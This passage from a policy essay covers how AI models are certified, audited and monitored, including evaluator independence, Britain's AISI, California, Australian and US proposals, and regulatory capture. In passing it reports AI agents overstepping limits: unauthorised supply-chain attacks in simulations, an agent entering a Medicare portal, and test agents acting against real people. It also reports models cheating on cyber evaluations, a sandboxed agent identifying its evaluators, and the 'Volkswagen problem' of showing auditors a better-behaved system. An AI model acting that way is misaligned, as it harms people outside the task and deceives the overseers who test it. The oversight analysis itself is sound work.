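3. If the model meets them, the certifier certifies it, and must withdraw the certificate if the model later falls short.
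4. If someone is injured and sues, the court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, provided that the model was certified at the time of the injury.

Suppose a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died. The patient's family would normally have to prove that the developer had been careless. Under the presumption, they would also have needed enough evidence to outweigh the certificate. An even earlier version made certification itself a defence to liability.

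Supporters saw legal protection as the incentive for companies to volunteer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill called it an "immunity shield." The committee also pointed out that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier, so Fathom stood to gain from the bill. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, opposed the bill.

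The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such shield. It requires a state agency to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. After that, developers may, but need not, hire one designated by the state. If someone sues, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

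Dropping the shield ensured that a weak certificate wouldn't block a justified lawsuit. It also removed most of the reward for getting certified, though insurers or large customers might still ask for an audit. The timetable is also slow. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about twentyfold between the law's signing and the deadline for the criteria.

### AVERI's levels of audit

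A licence or certificate means little unless people agree on what an auditor should examine. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work on this. He argues that AI companies shouldn't audit themselves, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

An AVERI-led paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes that auditors check a company's safety and security claims using information the public can't see. They would examine the company as well as its products, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes safety decisions. A test of a finished model wouldn't reveal, for example, that managers had overruled their safety team or that an intruder could copy the model.

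The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving outsiders more confidence in the findings. According to Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), they range from baseline transparency to "treaty-grade verification", which would have to satisfy even rival countries that distrusted each other. The paper recommends Level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. One difficulty is that a developer could show auditors a better-behaved system than the one it uses. Brundage calls this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and made its engines run cleaner during them.

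The levels are still voluntary recommendations, but Brundage expects insurers and AI companies, as well as regulators, to create demand for audits. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. One donor is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that would presumably benefit from more demand for audits among its customers. AVERI accepts free model use from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

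### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of new, very difficult mathematics problems. The following month OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while other leading models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped create the problems hadn't known either. One of Epoch's contractors complained in a post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most people had assumed the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

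Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract didn't stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch admitted it should have communicated with them better, and its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

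None of this proves that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that the score was wrong. But Epoch couldn't check when OpenAI publicised the result, because the set with hidden solutions wasn't finished. Readers also had no reason to ask for a check, because they didn't know that OpenAI owned the test.

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public. It still does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. Donations now bring in much more money. In October 2026 Epoch received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, which has supplied about 96% of the donations whose amounts Epoch lists. Epoch can therefore afford to lose any one corporate client, but it would struggle without Coefficient Giving. It also invests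 some of its funds in AI and chip stocks as part of a wider portfolio.

### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies set up the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work on good practice with academics and campaigners. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human-rights groups. The digital-rights organisation Access Now resigned that October after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now said civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" and that it hadn't found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

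Terah Lyons, the Partnership's director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat (*Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*) that companies were already making small changes, and cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge. She gave other examples but declined to name the companies, so outsiders could not check them.

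Access Now's departure was partly a policy disagreement, and a body that refuses to back a ban isn't necessarily under corporate control. Still, two of the members, Amazon and Microsoft, were well-known sellers of facial recognition, so any position that needed their agreement was unlikely to threaten that business. Better disclosure would have helped with FrontierMath, but it couldn't have solved this problem, because the Partnership's membership was already public. The Partnership did better at work that didn't require its members to agree on policy, such as the AI Incident Database, which it launched a month after Access Now left.

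The Partnership's current rules are meant to limit its funders' influence. Its main corporate gifts can't be tied to particular projects, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Companies and nonprofits have equal numbers of seats on the board, and directors don't decide what a project concludes. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) shows that companies supplied 53% of the organization's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy supplied the rest.

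### When verifiers compete for clients

If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to be lenient. Suppose two verifiers charge the same fee, but one approves nine out of ten applicants and the other approves six. A developer with a release date to meet will probably choose the first, and the stricter verifier will have to relax its tests or lose business.

Clark and Hadfield's remedy is to let private regulators compete on price and convenience but not on how well they achieve public goals. The government sets the same goal for all of them, and a lax regulator risks losing its licence when its clients miss that goal. This ought to work for frequent harms, but it works badly for rare disasters. To use invented numbers, if a strict regulator's clients had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lax one's had a 1 in 100 chance, the lax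 regulator would still have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The government usually couldn't tell from their records which regulator was lax. It could retest a sample of approved models, but it would then need the skilled staff and computers it was relying on private regulators to provide.

California's law lets a verifier charge market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, though a verifier that gives a client a failing result could still lose next year's contract. The state can withdraw a verifier's designation over a conflict of interest, and verifiers must report changes in their funding every year.

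Another remedy is to avoid the companies' money altogether, but nonprofits disagree about how far to go. METR takes no money from AI companies and no longer accepts donations from frontier developers' employees, which it once allowed within limits. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, accepts gifts from developers' staff and publishes the totals, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

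| Organisation | Money from companies or their employees | Other support and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None from AI companies; refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees | Uses large amounts of free model access |
| Transluce | None from AI developers in 2025, but 6% of revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees | Gives funders no editorial control |
| Epoch AI | Paid projects for several AI developers | Promises to disclose sponsorship and data access |
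| AVERI | No cash from frontier developers | Accepts free model use |
| Partnership on AI | 53% of 2025 revenue from companies | Equal board seats for companies and nonprofits |

Even METR depends on developers in other ways. Its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR told Curi (2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*) that he joined after the investigation had ended. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Others in the field reply that the field has always been small and that former company employees are often the people best able to test the models.

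Twelve research organisations, including METR and Transluce, formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote an independence standard called AEF-1. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman considers it too weak. One item on its checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer at the same time, but no item covers recent jobs or job offers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that a member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the answer on the form was still "No". The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

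Longer look-back periods and fuller disclosure would fix much of this with little added burden. Bak-Coleman's hardest objection to answer is that an evaluator may soften a report because it wants the company to invite it back. Funding evaluators through donations doesn't remove that incentive, since the company still decides who sees its unreleased models. A law could remove it by giving evaluators a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

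## The case for governments doing the monitoring themselves

Officials can't write or apply a law on access well unless they understand what the evaluators find. Supporters of public monitoring accept that laws take years to pass, and argue that governments should therefore start measuring AI systems long before they need to legislate. If governments left the measuring to industry, the people drafting the law would know less about the systems, and would probably write worse rules and take longer to do it.

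### What governments could measure for themselves

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made this argument in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge University. Clark, by then at Anthropic, had already joined Gillian Hadfield in proposing to license private regulators, so he has supported both public and private monitoring.

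They want governments to test AI products already on sale for bias, unreliability and dangerous uses, and repeat the tests often enough to notice changes. Governments would also track research, including how quickly benchmark scores rise and how much computing power, data and money the best results require. These figures could provide early warning. For example, if research on automated hacking advanced much faster than research on defence, a government could fund more defensive work before anyone used the hacking tools.

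Whittlestone and Clark's most developed example is face recognition. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that products from five companies performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. The following year NIST, the American standards agency, tested more than a hundred systems and published about 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Gender Shades had built on a dataset and method from NIST, so public measurement can help independent researchers as well as officials. Whittlestone and Clark would replace occasional audits like these with continuous testing.

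Governments could pay universities or companies for tasks that need deeper expertise, such as judging a technical breakthrough from research papers, but they would choose the questions and keep the combined datasets and search tools themselves. Doing this core work in-house would tie the results to decisions officials face, train public staff, and make the government less dependent on any one contractor.

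Whittlestone and Clark predicted three consequences if governments didn't build this capacity. Companies would exploit the gap in measurement to release harmful products. Officials would fall further behind until a release surprised them into "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Industry would then fund its own measurement schemes, designed around commercial interests. The improvised American orders of summer 2026 look much like the second prediction. SAFA fits part of the third, though it's too early to say whose interests its tests would serve. But the US government had a testing institute by 2026 and still improvised, so measurement alone evidently doesn't produce an orderly response.

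Their plan also had what now looks like a serious weakness. They expected governments to examine only what an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal work. Under that restriction, a government couldn't have tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because Anthropic had decided against a general release.

### Requirements that take effect automatically

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, want governments to have much more insight into AI and to decide in advance how to respond to what they see. The 25 co-authors first circulated the paper in 2023. Their central proposal is policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Strict requirements would apply soon if progress is fast and relax if it slows.

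Suppose a legislature had passed such a law in 2025. It might have required developers to offer a model only to vetted customers once it could take over a simulated company network in at least a fifth of attempts, until a regulator had approved its safeguards. Mythos completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, so the restriction would have applied immediately, without another vote. If no model had reached the threshold, developers would not have had to do anything.

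This addresses the pacing problem by having legislators debate and draft the law before it is needed. It also makes agreement easier, because a legislator who expects AI to stall can support a law that will impose little burden if they are right. Collingridge's dilemma remains in part, since legislators still have to guess which capabilities will matter, and a harm that nobody foresaw would have no trigger.

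If a law applies only to AI systems with a certain capability, its reach depends on how that capability is tested. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations can demonstrate a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, so they want large safety margins. AISI has since found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A statute that fixed every detail of a test would repeat the mistake Congress made with ozone. The law could instead name the capability and let an agency choose and update the test, but the agency would then have considerable discretion over when the law applied.

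Bengio and colleagues also doubt that governments can quickly become expert enough to judge every model themselves. They would make developers show that their models are safe by submitting a "safety case", a structured argument that identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards and presents evidence that the risk stays within set limits. Aviation and medical-device companies already prepare such arguments. Regulators would set the limits and employ experts to look for flaws in the argument. A weak model would need little paperwork, since a developer can easily show that a model is safe if it can't do anything dangerous. Governments would need the power to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

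### AISI's first three years

Britain has tried building public capacity without legal powers. In November 2023 it established AISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, as a directorate of the government's science department. AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than companies, which weakens the claim that governments can't hire the people they need.

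In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has since studied biological and chemical risks, persuasion, and safeguards as well as hacking. Several of its findings give governments information they could use directly:

- In May 2026 it reported that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well above that trend, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI.
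- In July it found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.
- In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

Defenders can use the open-weight result to estimate their deadline. If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. A government that learned in April what Mythos could do would have had perhaps four months to get hospitals and banks to fix their systems, and one without early access would have had less.

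Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has also found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. So a public body has already provided part of the common method that SAFA's founders say the field lacks.

A state institute can also use information that nobody would give a private tester. In 2024 AISI argued that state-backed evaluators can bring national-security expertise into their tests. For example, checking whether a model's advice on making a weapon would work may require classified information.

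AISI nevertheless remains cautious about telling companies what to do. In September 2026 the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, explains how the institute will contribute. It warns that AI progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. AISI plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

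This would overlap with SAFA's planned work on standards. The institute has no model to sell and no member companies to satisfy, which should make its advice more credible. But developers could ignore its advice, just as they could ignore SAFA's.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that Britain needed more than voluntary cooperation. In October it had heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), calls AISI's work invaluable but says voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company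 disagree about whether a model is safe.

The committee, whose members come from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The gaps cover all three jobs involved in keeping up with AI.

| Job | What the committee says Britain lacks |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Legal powers to obtain access to models; independent verification of safety claims; compulsory incident reporting; adequate protection for whistleblowers |
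| Setting standards | Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk; adequate controls on training and internal use; a requirement for evidence of safety before release; strong enough safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Enforcement | Powers to restrict or halt a model; adequate liability and redress for people harmed |

Defining acceptable risk matters most in deciding who should be in charge. The committee says such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". AISI can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but measurement cannot settle how much risk of a real break-in the public should accept in return for a better tool for repairing software. The people who would suffer from a real break-in can vote out a government, but they have no vote on SAFA's board.

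This argument would still hold if companies were much better at testing than governments. It supports having governments decide how much risk is acceptable, but they wouldn't necessarily have to measure that risk themselves. They could leave that to licensed private testers, as Hadfield and Clark propose.

The committee recommends combining targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also acknowledges that most of the leading models are built by American and Chinese firms, which are largely outside British jurisdiction. Britain could stop a company from selling a model to British customers but not from training it in Texas.

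A Commons committee can't make law, and ministers haven't committed themselves. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The same month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) identified a more basic problem, which is that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them.

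### California, Congress and Australia

Governments elsewhere have begun to give themselves legal powers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure and doesn't let the state block a release. The largest frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

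SB 53 covers more than a test just before release would. It also requires plans and risk reports for models that developers use internally, as do New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the American think tank IAPS. Hassabis's plan contains little about such models.

A group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another American think tank, studied how to make SB 53 work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's and presents the law as a way to produce the missing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then verify what the companies say.

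So far, California's approach relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. Singer and colleagues want the state to strengthen the supply of evaluators, make sure officials get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that could fully automate AI research. California must also decide which companies the rules cover, how detailed their plans must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's choices could spread to other states.

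The Carnegie project had the same difficulty with independence that nonprofits have. One of its contributors has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor joined the California government office that receives the incident reports.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go beyond disclosure by requiring outside evaluators to work inside the companies. These evaluators could see how managers responded to a worrying result months before the public heard of the model.

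*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate American proposal, would also place independent examiners inside companies, as the federal government does at large banks and nuclear plants. But first, NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards at each level, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories. They could perhaps meet that deadline, since the scale wouldn't need the international consensus that slows formal standards.

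Australia is moving because of an actual incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A rapid review followed, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that developers of the most sophisticated models would have six duties:

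1. keep models secure during development and use;
2. identify and manage serious risks;
3. submit models to independent evaluation;
4. tell the government quickly about significant incidents;
5. publish safety and security frameworks;
6. update their practices as standards change.

A dedicated AI safety regulator could penalise companies that failed to comply. The government expects to legislate in early 2027. When it announced the plan, it had not published a bill or decided what the penalties would be or exactly which developers the duties would cover. It has also suggested a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm.

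This is fast for legislation, but if the government introduces a bill in February 2027, eight months will have passed since the incident. At the five-month doubling time that AISI measured, the hacking tasks that models can complete would roughly triple in length in that time. Australia's experience supports the case for passing laws with triggers before an incident, although it often takes an incident to persuade politicians to act.

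### Microsoft asks for mandatory testing

In December 2026 Microsoft asked for much of what advocates of public monitoring want. Its president, Brad Smith, said voluntary disclosure requirements were not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, reports that Smith wants Congress to legislate in the first half of 2027 and give the government power to halt or delay the release of a frontier model it judges too dangerous.

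Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes three layers of checking. Companies would test their own models, qualified third parties would assess them independently, and governments would test for the most serious risks. The government tests would be compulsory before the release of any model at the "true frontier". Officials could draw on industry's standards and expertise but would keep authority over the requirements and the most important decisions.

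Legislation would also give governments powers to use later. A government could begin by asking for more information or testing, then impose conditions on how a company deployed a model. If necessary, it could restrict access to computing power or place the model under stronger public control. Like Bengio and colleagues, Microsoft wants the legal authority in place before a crisis. The main difference is that a test result would automatically trigger the requirements Bengio and colleagues propose, while Microsoft's plan appears to let officials decide when to use each power.

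Microsoft has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated, because it is a major investor in OpenAI, builds its own models and sells computing power to other developers. Some of its proposals would nonetheless impose costs on its own business, such as requiring cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model. Its plan would exempt open-weight models, whereas the Commons committee wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. If the most capable open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones, exempting them is hard to defend, because people would already have copies of a model by the time it proved dangerous.

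### Politics, accidents and rigid rules

Governments can misuse a monitor or interfere with someone else's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies finished their own reviews. AISI had no legal power to insist on access, which resumed after 17 days. A similar delay could use up most of the testing period before a release.

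One reply is that industry-led monitoring wouldn't avoid this problem, because the White House put its request to the developers and could just as easily ask them to withhold models from SAFA or METR. Legal powers offer some protection. Britain could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model there, and a developer could then point to the law if Washington objected. This wouldn't help if the United States used export controls to forbid the transfer, or if the developer stayed out of the British market.

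Informal arrangements leave even more room for pressure. In July the US government was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the framework was truly voluntary. If a statute set out who may delay a model's release, for how long and on what evidence, a court could at least check whether officials had followed it.

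Having several public testers also limits the damage when one loses access or its government interferes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, which completed its first guide to best practice in July. Its members can compare methods and repeat each other's tests, but most of them depend on the same few American companies for models to test.

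Another worry is that government testers could leak a company's secrets or cause harm themselves. AISI caused harm in 2026, when AI agents with internet access went beyond their task in a routine hacking evaluation and took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It was ready to resume most of its evaluation work by the start of October.

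OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents that summer, so careless testing isn't limited to governments. AISI also published what went wrong, which a company worried about its reputation might not have done. But the incident counts against giving unreleased models to every agency that asks. AISI had learned in April that even an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, could work out the institute's name and infer who one of its operators was. Government testers need security comparable to the developers' own, and they can reduce the risk of theft by running tests on the developer's machines instead of keeping copies of the model.

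Critics also expect public rules to be rigid and soon out of date. SB 53 avoids some of this by letting developers choose their methods, but that makes compliance harder to judge. Microsoft's graduated powers are flexible too, but a developer couldn't know in advance how officials would use them. Automatic triggers are more predictable, though one faulty test could delay a harmless model.

A law could combine the two approaches. A high score on a danger test could automatically delay a release for a few weeks, during which the developer could challenge the result and testers could repeat the test. Officials who wanted a longer delay would have to publish their reasons and defend them in court if the developer sued.

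## The case against companies setting their own standards, and the safeguards proposed

A law based on test scores would need someone to decide what counts as a high score. Developers know the tests best, so legislators will be tempted to let them write the standard. The main argument against this is that a committee drawn from a few companies is likely to write down what those companies already do, even if it acts in good faith, because engineers usually believe in the methods they work with.

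### Stigler's theory of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He described regulation as something industries seek and politicians supply, and thought it was usually "designed and operated primarily" for the industry's benefit. Suppose a rule would gain five companies $20 million each and cost 100 million people a dollar each. The companies will hire lobbyists to get it, while hardly anyone will read a draft rule to save a dollar.

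Stigler expected industries to ask for subsidies, help fixing prices, restrictions on substitutes and barriers to new competitors. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, while farmers who used trucks wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers had more trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. A similar test on occupational licensing gave weaker results.

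Stigler's theory of regulatory capture was about government regulators, so it is no reason to trust the state more than industry. But capture is easier when a body is run by its members, because they don't have to win over an official first.

The best evidence on capture in AI comes from interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts how companies influence American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss), 13 advocacy such as lobbying, 10 influence over academics, and nine control over the information officials receive. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Seventeen interviews can't show how often companies succeed, but they suggest what to look for in a body like SAFA.

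### What could go wrong at a body like SAFA

SAFA's members could set thresholds just above their own models' scores. The newer version of Mythos took over AISI's simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic would have had to provide extra safeguards at once if SAFA had required them at 5 successes in 10, but not if the threshold had been 7. A committee could defend either number, because nobody knows how a score in a simulation translates into real damage.

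Developers already choose their own thresholds with "virtually no oversight", according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. Anthropic's proposed transparency rules would largely keep this arrangement. Each company would publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the standards and tests it meant to use. Before deploying a frontier model, it would confirm that it had implemented the plan, but a company with a lax plan could still comply in full.

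A committee may also leave out harms that don't worry its members. Hassabis's plan concentrates on the most severe dangers. Anthropic has sent American lawmakers a draft law, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). It would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a chatbot that encouraged people to harm themselves wouldn't count, however many users it affected.

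That limit is defensible for a power as drastic as blocking a launch, since other laws can deal with other harms. It would work less well for SAFA's tests, because customers may assume that a model that passes is safe in general.

Testing costs could also keep rivals out. Suppose a full set of tests costs $5 million. That is a tenth of revenue for a developer earning $50 million, but only 0.025% for one earning $20 billion. Hassabis would exempt models below the thresholds, but a body run by the largest developers could lower those thresholds as smaller rivals improved.

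Some requirements would exclude rivals even if they were inexpensive to meet. A standard might say that developers must be able to cut off an abusive customer. A company can do that if it runs its model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights. The requirement has a real safety purpose, but it would also help companies that sell closed models. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety or commercial advantage was the main reason for adopting it.

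A voluntary standard can also give politicians a reason to put off a law. The White House reportedly wants the companies to agree on standards first, so slow progress at SAFA could delay federal action even if nobody intends that. The companies have supported some regulation, however. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act while it was planning SAFA, and Anthropic's draft law would let the government stop Anthropic's own releases. Still, a company that drafts a law gets to choose which harms it covers.

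Finally, SAFA would depend on its members for money, and probably for many of its staff and most of its information. Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lawfare Daily*, describe how AI companies hire the competent auditors and then ask why there are none outside the companies. Information is an even harder problem, because if SAFA publishes its thresholds, a developer can run the tests privately and submit a model only once it knows the model will pass. SAFA would then never learn about the failed attempts.

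### Cohere's "cartel" charge and other objections

Aidan Gomez of Cohere published his attack on the large American developers on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect, The Straits Times reports. He has also said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be left in charge of making AI safe, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

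Cohere competes with SAFA's founders, so it would gain if customers distrusted their standards. But Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has made the same charge. He says the largest companies want "cartel-like policy", though he also calls coordination on safety "a very hard problem" (Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026)).

A cartel in the strict sense limits what its members produce, usually to keep prices high. Gomez's word fits SAFA's planned tasks poorly, because agreeing on how to test for hacking skills doesn't limit production. It fits a coordinated slowdown much better, because customers would have fewer new models to choose from. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported Amodei's call to slow down.

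Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, thinks technology executives are too competitive to form a cartel, and Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of one. If she's right, customers have less to fear, but SAFA would also have trouble getting its members to accept a costly decision.

Developers of open models worry that the large closed companies will write rules that only closed models can meet. The open developers have powerful allies. Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, reported that in July 2026 the biggest names in AI, apart from Anthropic, signed a letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang supporting open-weight models. But the letter was general, and its signatories did not commit to a particular threshold. Exempting open models from the rules would remove the worry, but it would also let through models that nobody could withdraw after release.

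Other critics object to self-policing no matter which companies belong to SAFA. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive and British deputy prime minister, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. Neither runs a company that would compete with SAFA's members, so the suspicion about Cohere's motives applies less to them. Their objection is also harder to satisfy, because AI companies would still be judging themselves even if SAFA admitted Cohere and Meta.

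### Who sits on the EU's AI standards committee

The European Union already gives privately written AI standards legal weight. JTC 21, a committee set up by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the technical standards that support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the European Commission has formally recognised a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

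In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory examined the employers of 143 members of JTC 21, which was writing these standards. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies, while 9% came from civil-society groups. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies.

The 55% figure depends on grouping consultancies with companies. That is reasonable if the consultants work for technology firms, but some may advise small businesses or public bodies. Counting members also doesn't measure their influence. Someone whose employer pays them to attend every meeting can shape a text more than three volunteers who come when they have time, so the figure could overstate or understate industry's power.

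Defenders of the system can point out that companies know how the products work and will have to apply the standards. National standards bodies, not individual members, cast the formal votes. EU law also requires the standards organisations to help consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses take part, and the Commission can refuse to recognise a standard that doesn't meet the law's requirements. These checks make JTC 21 more accountable than SAFA would be. But they work best when the text is nearly finished, and the Commission can notice a gap in a technical standard only if someone on its side understands the subject well enough.

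### The Council on Foreign Relations design

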